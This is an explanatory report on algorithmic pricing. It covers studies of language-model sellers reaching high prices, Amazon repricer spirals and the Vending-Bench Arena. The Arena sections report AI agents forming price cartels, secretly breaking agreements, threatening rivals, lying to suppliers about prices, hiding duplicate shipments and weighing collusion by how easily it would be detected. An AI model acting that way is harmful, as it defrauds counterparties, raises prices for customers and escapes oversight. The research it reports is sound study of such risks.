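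Two American lawsuits may reveal more about what the software does. TechSpot's *Gas stations accused of using AI to inflate fuel prices in class-action lawsuit* (2026) describes a case in California against BP, Walmart and other petrol retailers. The Blaze's *Is AI keeping your gas prices artificially high?* (2026) reports that drivers filed a similar lawsuit in Philadelphia on 25 November against several retailers and the software company Kalibrate. These drivers claim that competing retailers used Kalibrate's software to share sensitive information and coordinate prices. Kalibrate disputes this, and neither case has established that anyone broke the law.

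Stations may not need software that learns in order to avoid price wars. In 2024, Kalibrate published advice that small chains change prices by only two or three cents at a time to avoid provoking their competitors. A manager could set this as a fixed rule in a pricing program on the day it was installed.

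## Language models that set prices in simulated markets

A shop can now use a language model to set prices without training it first. The shop gives the model its recent prices and sales, asks for a new price and can get a plausible answer on the first day. The Q-learning sellers needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, which was a good reason to doubt that they would do so in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that two language models reached high prices within 300 periods, though they could not exchange messages and had not been asked to cooperate. Later experiments found high prices in some markets but not in others, depending on which model the sellers used, what information it received and who else was selling.

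### What each seller sees

Fish and colleagues used the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning, which has a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They multiplied the quantities by 100, so that an agent reads about 47 units sold instead of 0.47. In two thirds of the runs they also multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, because a language model may react to the size of a number even when the economics are the same.

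In every period, each seller's program sends the model a new request. It contains the goal, the unit cost, a price ceiling, and a table of the last 100 periods with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit. It doesn't include the demand formula or any indication that the rival is also software.

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each answer includes two short notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the program pastes into the seller's next request. An insight might be that sales drop sharply above 1.90, and a plan might be to hold the price at 1.80 for five periods. The model must also explain its reasoning before it names a price. The rival never sees these notes, so the sellers can influence each other only through their prices.

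Fish and colleagues collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, which had done best at setting prices for a seller with no rival.

### What a few words in the prompt changed

The study compared two prompts, both with instructions to make long-run profit the top priority and explore many pricing strategies. The first also included an instruction to do nothing that undermines profit. The second added permission to use risky or aggressive options for gathering data, a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales, and advice to settle on a strategy only once the agent was confident.

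Each prompt was run 21 times. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Agents given the first prompt charged clearly more than those given the second, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. Agents given the second prompt charged 1.69 on average and had a profit gain of 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the Q-learning sellers.

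The second prompt added a remark about undercutting, encouraged risk and discouraged settling early, so the comparison cannot show which of these three changes lowered prices. Agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes when asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so the remark at most drew attention to information the model already had.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which is several generations newer than GPT-4, at a high reasoning setting. They again did 21 runs but used only the first prompt, so it remains untested whether the newer model's prices would also fall under the second. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but the profit gain was only about 0.43. It would have been about 0.89 if both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, so prices must have varied a good deal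 between the sellers, over time or from run to run. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, but it earned less than GPT-4 had.

Fish and colleagues also rewrote the second prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, practically the same as before, although the theory of tacit collusion predicts that a seller that gives little weight to future profit will undercut. The agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future while playing down its importance.

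Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that prices were higher when sellers were more patient. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, for the sellers and told each one the time horizon over which to maximise profit. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 10% above it with one patient and one short-sighted seller, and roughly at that level with two short-sighted sellers.

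The two studies used different models, but the wording of the prompts may be enough to explain the conflict. The prompt by Fish and colleagues did not say how strongly sellers should prefer early profit, whereas Keppo and colleagues specified how far ahead profit counted. A seller can prefer early profit and still have a discount factor of 0.99, well above the 0.5 that two identical sellers need to sustain a high price in the basic theory.

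Part of the 10% increase in the mixed pair may arise without cooperation. In the market Fish and colleagues used, a seller whose rival charges 1.78 earns the most in a single period by charging about 1.61, which is 9% above the competitive price. A short-sighted seller will therefore charge more than usual if its rival holds a high price for any reason.

### Are price wars the reason?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of these sentences came from agents given the first prompt, who also set higher prices. This is only a correlation, and a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

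The researchers therefore changed the notes to see how the price would respond. They reset each of the 42 runs to a point between periods 2 and 13 and replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops because of the risk of a price war. The model then set its price again, and the researchers compared this price with the original one. Repeating this with three different sentences, for two sellers and 12 periods in each run, gave 3,024 comparisons.

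The inserted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. This is about 4% of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus cost, or 0.92), though Fish and colleagues report about 5%. The increase was 0.058 for the second prompt but only 0.020 for the first, which would be expected if the first prompt already led the model to avoid price wars.

When the researchers deleted the old notes in the same way but inserted plans to undercut, the price fell by 0.038. So the content of the notes affects prices, even if deleting them also has an effect. The test is weaker evidence about why prices are still high after 300 periods, because it measures only the next price, early in a run, and the effect is small.

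The sellers also reacted only mildly to each other. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower than usual, an agent with the first prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and one with the second prompt only about 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but if it is one, the punishment is weak. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.62. If the average reaction under the first prompt applied to a cut of this size, the rival would gradually lower its price to about 1.75. The seller that made the cut would then earn 0.341 per period instead of 0.323, so the punishment would not deter it. The average may, however, hide stronger reactions to large cuts.

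Sellers in a later experiment often did not react when a rival undercut them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a similar market for 200 periods, using the cheapest model from each of four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek) with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and could write two notes of up to 40 words. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the period after being undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Prices stayed high anyway, because these sellers had mostly stopped changing them.

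In some runs, the sellers had clearly not worked out what was profitable. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. But in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had charged in the first period. At that price, about 93% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns 0.034. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 would earn 0.49 if the others stayed at 3.00. If they all matched the cut immediately, it would still earn 0.20, about six times what it earned at 3.00. The agents nevertheless wrote in their notes that 3.00 was a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

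The threat of retaliation cannot explain why the sellers kept a price when all of them would have earned more by changing it together. They had stopped searching for a better price, much like the Q-learning programs that stopped exploring too early. Avoiding price wars may still have helped keep prices up in the runs that settled below 3.00, but Lee did not test this by changing the notes.

### The choice of model and the number of sellers

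The four model families produced very different results in the same market with the same prompt. The table shows Lee's averages over the last 50 periods of runs in which all four sellers used the same model. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
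| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |

The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but earned the lowest profits. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 and most customers stopped buying. Customers paid more than a cartel would have charged, but a regulator that looked only at profits would mistake the low profits for a sign of fierce competition.

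The GPT result also shows instability, since neither costs nor demand changed during the runs. The GPT agents' notes contain no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap becomes too large. If every seller follows a rule like this, prices follow whichever seller moved last, and nothing in the rule brings them back.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that a larger number of sellers breaks up collusion. In their experiment, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. With five, sustained collusion did not emerge before the experiment ended.

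Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found for four sellers using DeepSeek-R1. But four Claude sellers in Lee's market charged 44% more. The drop between three and four sellers may therefore reflect DeepSeek's behavior more than that of language models in general. The agreement between the two DeepSeek results may also be a coincidence, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, while Lee had switched reasoning off.

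### What the model can observe

Undercutting is much more profitable in a market with identical goods, like the one in the two-depot example, so such a market is a harder test. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of using a model in this kind of market.

In one setup, which was close to the method of Fish and colleagues, the model saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two such agents kept prices far above the competitive level, and customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade.

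The other method costs less to run because it needs fewer requests to the model. The model saw only a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices. Once every 25 or 50 periods, it set the probability of charging each price on a list, and a program drew the actual prices from those probabilities. Two of these agents were soon charging close to the competitive price, and customers received 95% of the gains. For cheap goods, a seller might choose this method just to save on model fees, which would unintentionally benefit customers.

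To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the logit market and changed one thing at a time. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level when the model gave odds instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices cut the average price increase by roughly half, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. A short but detailed history did not lower prices, so the type of information seems to matter more than the amount. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so these effect sizes are rough.

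Keppo and colleagues also found that the price increase fell from 22% to 7% when one seller had less access to its competitor's past prices than the other did. In their theory, the less informed seller cannot reliably detect a price cut, so its threat to punish one is not credible.

Hiding a rival's prices from a seller may not protect customers if the rival keeps its prices high. In one run with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only its own results. The first kept returning to high prices. The second learned from its own sales that it could charge more and still find customers, so it raised its price too. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with a competitive price of at most about 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36. When both agents could see prices, the average in the last 100 periods was almost exactly at the ceiling. These are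 single runs, but they show how a carrier whose agent cannot see rivals' private rates might still learn to charge more.

A simple pricing rule can also help a language model to raise prices, even if the rule wasn't designed to cooperate. Bichler and colleagues tested a language model against a seller that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it by one step after every failure to sell. From the third period on, the language model charged the same price as its rival. The two then split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so both prices rose together and reached the ceiling in period 21. Many Dutch petrol stations use fixed rules, though not necessarily this one, so this may happen in markets with only one language model.

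Prices were not always high when language models faced more sophisticated rivals. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learning seller and found prices only 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% above when it was still learning. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, a fast learning algorithm that could see rival prices set its own price one or two steps below the language model's and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both sellers' prices fell.

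### Who raises the price and who profits

When sellers use different models, those that keep their prices high often earn less than their rivals. Lee's clearest example is a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That gap gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. DeepSeek was ahead in 14 of 20 runs and Gemini in one, and they were level in the other five.

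Gemini sellers raised the price level in this market by starting higher. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped adjusting them, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. The profit gain was 0.92 with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, more than in all-Gemini or all-Claude markets. With two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers it was 0.33, less than the average of 0.52 for all-Claude and all-DeepSeek markets.

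These comparisons are suggestive at best, because none of the differences between the two-model markets and their single-model counterparts is statistically significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The evidence on stability is much stronger. Only 6 of 60 two-model runs settled when two of the sellers used GPT, compared with 50 of 60 when none did.

In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In a market with one seller run by each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and half of the runs ended near the competitive level.

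Fish and colleagues found a similar division when agents using their two prompts competed. The agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more than its rival, which used the first prompt. That rival also charged less than it had against a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues found that when a large model competed with a small one, the large model led and the small one followed, with prices 21% above the competitive level. Prices were nearly as high as when two equally large models competed, so the difference in ability did not protect customers from high prices.

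The follower does not always earn more. In a run by Bichler and colleagues with the newer model GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent with the full price history earned 96% of the profit against a similar agent that saw only a summary. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with the summary earned 86%. Either result could be due to chance, since each pairing had only one run.

A seller that wants the larger share should therefore prefer an agent that lets its rival keep the price high. If every seller chooses such an agent, no agent will keep the price high. The experiments do not show whether sellers would all make this choice, because the researchers chose the prompts and models, and no seller could change them in response to poor results.

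### When both sellers ask the same model

Competing sellers may well use the same model, because only a few companies offer the leading ones. Fish and colleagues add that sellers could even share a prompt, since OpenAI lets users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, including some for pricing. Cao and Hu (2026) study the theory of two sellers that rely on one model.

An invented example shows how this could raise prices. Suppose the two depots from the first section ask the same model each week whether to charge €10 or €6, and it gives each answer half the time. If both charge €10, each earns €1,800 above variable cost, and if both charge €6, each earns €1,000. If they charge different prices, the cheaper depot earns €2,000 and the other earns nothing.

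If the model's two answers are independent, a depot advised to charge €10 earns €900 on average, because its rival undercuts it half the time. A depot advised to charge €6 earns €1,500. Retraining the model on these results will make it recommend €6 more often.

Now suppose the model reads the same market news for both depots and gives them the same answer 90% of the time. A depot that hears "€10" then earns

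0.9 × €1,800 + 0.1 × €0 = €1,620

on average, and one that hears "€6" earns

0.9 × €1,000 + 0.1 × €2,000 = €1,100

Retraining now favours the high price, as it does whenever the answers match more than about 71% of the time. The depots have not communicated or threatened each other. The €10 price looks profitable in the results because a depot told to charge it usually has a rival that was told the same.

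Each depot could still raise its average earnings from €1,620 to €1,900 by charging €6 whenever the model recommends €10. The high price therefore lasts only while both owners trust the model or never test it.

Lee's experiment, which involved no retraining, gives some evidence on whether sharing a model matters in practice. The average profit gain was 0.40 in markets where all sellers used the same model and 0.31 in mixed markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in an earlier study of pairs of language models, found broadly similar collusion whether or not the two models came from the same company. Sellers do not seem to need a shared model to reach high prices, and the results for four GPT sellers show that sharing one does not guarantee that those prices are profitable.

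### How far this applies to real sellers

Some companies already use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. These examples don't show how often a language model picks the final price. Bichler and colleagues describe designs for shopping software in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. None of the four experiments included such a person.

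None of the four experiments measured prices that real customers paid. Their sellers offered one product at a constant cost, never ran out of stock and never faced a new competitor. Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand varied slightly at random, and when one seller had a better product. A depot that posts its fees is somewhat like these sellers, but its space is limited, and once it is full, a lower fee can't bring in more business. Real sellers may also be able to communicate with each other, which all four experiments ruled out.

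A seller that tests its agent carefully still cannot be sure that the result will last. Lee ran half of the simulations on one day in September 2026 and half on the next, with identical settings. In the market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the profit gain was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. With ten runs a day and eleven markets to compare, one large gap could be chance. But Lee could not rule out that one of the models had changed overnight, since they run on their providers' computers.

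## Vending-Bench Arena: competing AI sellers that can message each other

The language-model sellers in the earlier pricing experiments could not message each other, but those in Vending-Bench Arena can. Each agent in this simulation runs one vending machine, buys its own stock and sets its own prices, so it is closer to a logistics node than a seller that only sets prices is. Several agents have used email to fix prices. This was explicit collusion, but the agents soon broke many of their agreements.

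### One machine for one year

The Arena grew out of *Vending-Bench 2*, a solo test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, and moves delivered goods from a storage room to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

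Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade goods, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option. The market is therefore closer to the two depots, where a cent's difference decides who gets the business, than to the market in which Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning.

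### Cartels from February to June

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 entered the Arena in February 2026. According to Claude World, it organised a price-fixing cartel on its own initiative and recruited all three competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

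Steering a rival to an expensive supplier can be more profitable than making an agreement with it. Suppose one seller buys water at $1.50 a bottle and its only rival pays $1.80. The rival loses money at any price below $1.80, so the first seller can charge $1.79, take nearly every customer and earn 29 cents a bottle without the rival promising anything.

In May, Claude Opus 4.8 competed with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, but in one case it accepted an agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price. In one email, it warned that a rival called Eastport "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom" because the other two had more money in reserve. Researchers had to force a price cut to find out whether the Q-learning sellers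 would punish it, but Opus 4.8 put its reward-punishment scheme in writing, offering to hold its prices if the other seller restored theirs.

The June round replaced Opus 4.7 with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices in the five games. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in an earlier round against Opus 4.7. Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which explains part of the difference between the two Claude models. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

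Opus 4.8 fixed prices in May and Fable 5 did so in June, and each finished behind both of its rivals. They may have earned less because they kept their prices up while rivals undercut them, as in Lee's experiment, but bad management is at least as likely an explanation. Opus 4.8 sent large sums to fraudulent wholesalers and left its machine mostly empty, and Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.7 even when it had no competitors.

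### The $2.15 floor

In July the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew they were writing to other AIs, according to Inc. Russia. But each used a human pseudonym, so none could tell which model was behind which name.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The bottles cost $1.50, and Sol argued that everyone would profit. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then demanded that the simulated management fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

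An agent earns 65 cents on a bottle of water sold at $2.15 and 64 cents on one sold at $2.14. Suppose 30 customers a day (an invented number) each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and machines with the same price share them equally. The table shows what each agent would earn from water in a day.

| Prices | Sol | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
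| Sol charges $2.14 | $19.20 | $0 | $0 |
| Sol and Opus 5 charge $2.14 | $9.60 | $9.60 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| All charge $1.51 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

Sol almost triples its profit by cutting its price one cent a bottle. Opus 5 earns nothing until it matches the cut, and then earns more than it did when everyone kept the agreement. Their extra profit comes from the agent that keeps the agreement longest.

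Matching Sol's price is also a very weak punishment. Sol gains $12.70 on the first day. Once all three machines charge $2.14, it earns only 10 cents a day less than it did under the agreement, so its rivals would need 127 days to wipe out that gain. If they went straight to $1.51, they could do it in two days. But a price war would cost them as much per day as it cost Sol, and they would have to convince Sol in advance that they would start one.

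As with the two depots, undercutting can continue below $2.14, down to $1.51, just above cost. At that price, each machine would make 10 cents a day on water, too little to pay the $2 fee unless other products made up the difference.

Limited stock would make cheating less attractive. If Sol's machine held only 15 bottles, Sol would earn $9.60 on the first day of its price cut, so it would gain $3.10 instead of $12.70, and the other two machines would still have customers. Sol probably had enough stock for everyone, since Opus 5 sold no water after the cut.

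Three identical sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to hold a high price, according to the formula from Ivaldi and colleagues. Agents that can reprice every day and care only about the year-end balance are patient enough. But the formula assumes no known last period, and the Arena has one. On the last day nobody can punish a price cut, so every agent should make one. An agent that expects this has no reason to keep its price high the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The agents evidently do not always reason this way. By Opus 4.8's own account, one of its agreements in May "held perfectly".

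### Broken agreements and other ways to control a rival

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 may not have been the least reliable partner, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break.

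Some of the breaches were secret. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. During that week, Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals, which put it in much the same position as in the third row of the table.

Opus 5 also tried to divide the market by product, so that each machine would sell things the others didn't. Such a deal may be easier to keep than a price floor, because an agent can cut a price at once but has to order a forbidden product and wait for delivery before selling it. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 sometimes planned to break an agreement while still negotiating it, by undercutting its partners on the most profitable items.

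A third method was to become the rivals' supplier. Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its preferred retail prices. It threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had planned something similar in June, writing that it could lock a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Unlike a cartel member, a supplier can punish a competitor that cuts prices by withdrawing its discount. This costs the supplier less than a price war would, because it doesn't have to lower its own retail prices.

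### What the agents earned

The $11,182 that press reports often give as Opus 5's July result comes from Andon Labs' leaderboard for the solo test, in which Opus 5 had no competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) wrongly presents it as the highest average balance among the three competing machines, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* wrongly attributes it to "competitive vending machine operation".

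Andon Labs published both kinds of result for the September round, in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 competed.

| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | In the Arena (average of four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three earned less with competitors nearby. None of them colluded, so the table can't show how much they would have earned as a cartel.

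### A round without cartels

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in September and never took part in it. Opus 5 joined a cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 joined none in its four. If the two models were equally likely to join a cartel, a split this clean would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, which could have affected the result, but its roughly thirty rejections suggest that it had opportunities to collude.

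Opus 5.5 was less scrupulous with suppliers. In one solo run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another wholesaler it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied its real purchase prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, which excludes ordinary memory errors.

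GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before, and kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If an owner had tested these agents only for price-fixing, all three would have passed.

Lying to suppliers affects the market differently from forming a cartel. If a false quote lowers the agent's cost for a soda from $1.35 to $1.00, the supplier loses 35 cents, and the customer may benefit if competition forces the agent to pass on some of the saving. The tactic would probably work less well once many buyers used it, because suppliers would stop believing even true quotes.

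### Doubts about the Arena

Each round consists of only a few games, and the competitors change from one to the next. GPT-5.5 joined cartels in one line-up and refused every invitation in another, so whether an agent colludes may depend partly on its competitors. Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. There is strong evidence that some models form cartels under these conditions, but the evidence for most rankings of one model against another is weak.

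It is also hard to tell from the Arena how much email itself raises prices, because the agents could write to each other in every round, and language models have reached high prices in other markets without any messages. A fairer test would run the same three models with email switched off and compare what customers paid.

Another objection is that the agents are told only to maximize profit. In the earlier pricing experiments, a few words in a prompt could change prices considerably, and a real owner would presumably add some limits. Still, Opus 5.5 had the same goal and refused to collude. The profit goal gives agents a reason to form cartels, but how they respond depends on the model.

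The simulation doesn't punish cartels either. TechRepublic reports that every complaint to management received the same automatic reply, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon". Opus 4.8 still took the risk of punishment into account. It considered whether another agent might report it before joining one agreement, and turned down a different one as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on ethical grounds. A market with real fines might therefore have fewer cartels than the Arena, at least among agents that reason like Opus 4.8.

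It might also have better hidden ones. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same game considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the model's limits follow how easily others could detect an act and not how much harm it does. If so, agents that expect an audit may move from explicit agreements to quieter forms of coordination. (Whether an agreement between two programs is unlawful at all is a separate question, which competition law has to answer.)

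The hardest objection to assess is that the models often recognise the simulation, so a model that cheats in it might still behave properly with real customers. Fable 5's reasoning treated skipping a refund as reasonable because the customer was "part of the simulation anyway". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company that runs the Arena, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has established this for AI models, Inc. Russia reports. It is equally unproven that the models would cheat in a real shop. Other tests don't settle the question either. Anthropic's own evaluation, published a few days before the July results, found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, according to TechFeed.

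Real trading would be better evidence, but so far it mostly shows agents struggling to stay in business. In December 2025, one Claude agent ran a vending kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* while a second acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and failed after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The kiosk had no competitor, so the trial could not test whether rival sellers would collude.

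Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has AI agents invent real businesses and compete for the highest profit. The agents do not sell the same product in the same place, so they have little reason to fix prices, and several have hardly any customers. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, was listed with two sales and a loss of $503.

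## Repricing software in online shops: undercutting, resets and runaway prices

On 18 April 2011, an Amazon seller was asking $23,698,655.93 for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how fruit flies develop. Two sellers were each using a fixed rule that multiplied the other's price. Neither price came from a language model or software that learns. Most programs that change prices automatically, known as repricers, still follow fixed rules, and real customers pay the prices they set.

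### How a book came to cost $23.7 million

The biologist Michael Eisen followed the listings and described the pattern in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Only two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if a customer placed an order, so it had to charge more than its rival.

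After a round in which both sellers reprice, each price is higher by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Together, the two rules raise the price by about 27% per round, which doubles it in three rounds. The table shows the resulting prices, starting from profnath's price when Eisen's laboratory found the listing.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
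| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 5 | $5,680,525 | $7,217,612 |
| 10 | $18,651,736 | $23,698,690 |

Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the figure for round 2, and the peak was within $35 of the figure for round 10. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath then noticed. The next day profnath was asking $106.23, and bordeebook soon asked $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. Under the two rules, prices would have taken 51 rounds to return to the peak from there.

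The general condition is simple. If one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's, then after *n* rounds

price = starting price × (*a* × *b*)^*n*

If *a* × *b* is above 1, the price rises without limit. If it is below 1, the price falls towards zero or any minimum the sellers have set. Suppose two depots each charge 1% less than the other. The product is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and a fee of €10 falls below the variable cost of €4 after 46 rounds. If both depots reprice every minute, that takes about three quarters of an hour.

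The formula does not include costs or demand, so neither can limit the price unless someone adds them to the rules. A price cap would have stopped the book spiral, but the price would then have stayed at the cap.

### Price wars that start again

The software sellers in Kephart's simulations each calculated which price would earn the most given their rivals' current prices, rather than multiplying those prices. This produced an Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers usually undercut their rivals slightly, then jumped back to a high price once prices were so low that doing so earned more.

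Suppose two online shops sell the same cable, which costs each of them €4. Of 100 customers a day, 60 compare prices and buy from the cheaper shop. The other 40 never compare, and each shop gets 20 of them. Nobody pays more than €10. The shops price in whole euros and take turns repricing, one each day. Both start at €10.

| Day | Shop that reprices | New price | Rival's price | Its profit that day |
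|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | €9 | €10 | €400 |
| 2 | B | €8 | €9 | €320 |
| 3 | A | €7 | €8 | €240 |
| 4 | B | €6 | €7 | €160 |
| 5 | A | €10 | €6 | €120 |
| 6 | B | €9 | €10 | €400 |

On day 5, Shop A could charge €5 and earn €80, or match Shop B's €6 and earn €100. At €10 it would sell only to the 20 customers who never compare prices, but it would earn €120. Shop B can then raise its own price to €9 and still be cheaper. Over a full cycle customers pay €7.52 on average, although neither shop plans beyond the current day.

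Prices cycle only when sellers compete closely. In *Dynamics of price formation on complex networks*, the prices of two simulated sellers on a chain of 50 locations went through Edgeworth cycles when the sellers were close enough together. When they were farther apart, their prices settled at steady levels or fluctuated irregularly around them. Prices at two depots on the same road are therefore more likely to cycle than prices at two depots in different towns.

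### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) studied repricers in a real market, Amazon. Sellers of the same product on Amazon share one page, and most customers buy through its Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button. Amazon usually gives the Buy Box to the cheapest offer, and a seller that loses it loses most of its sales.

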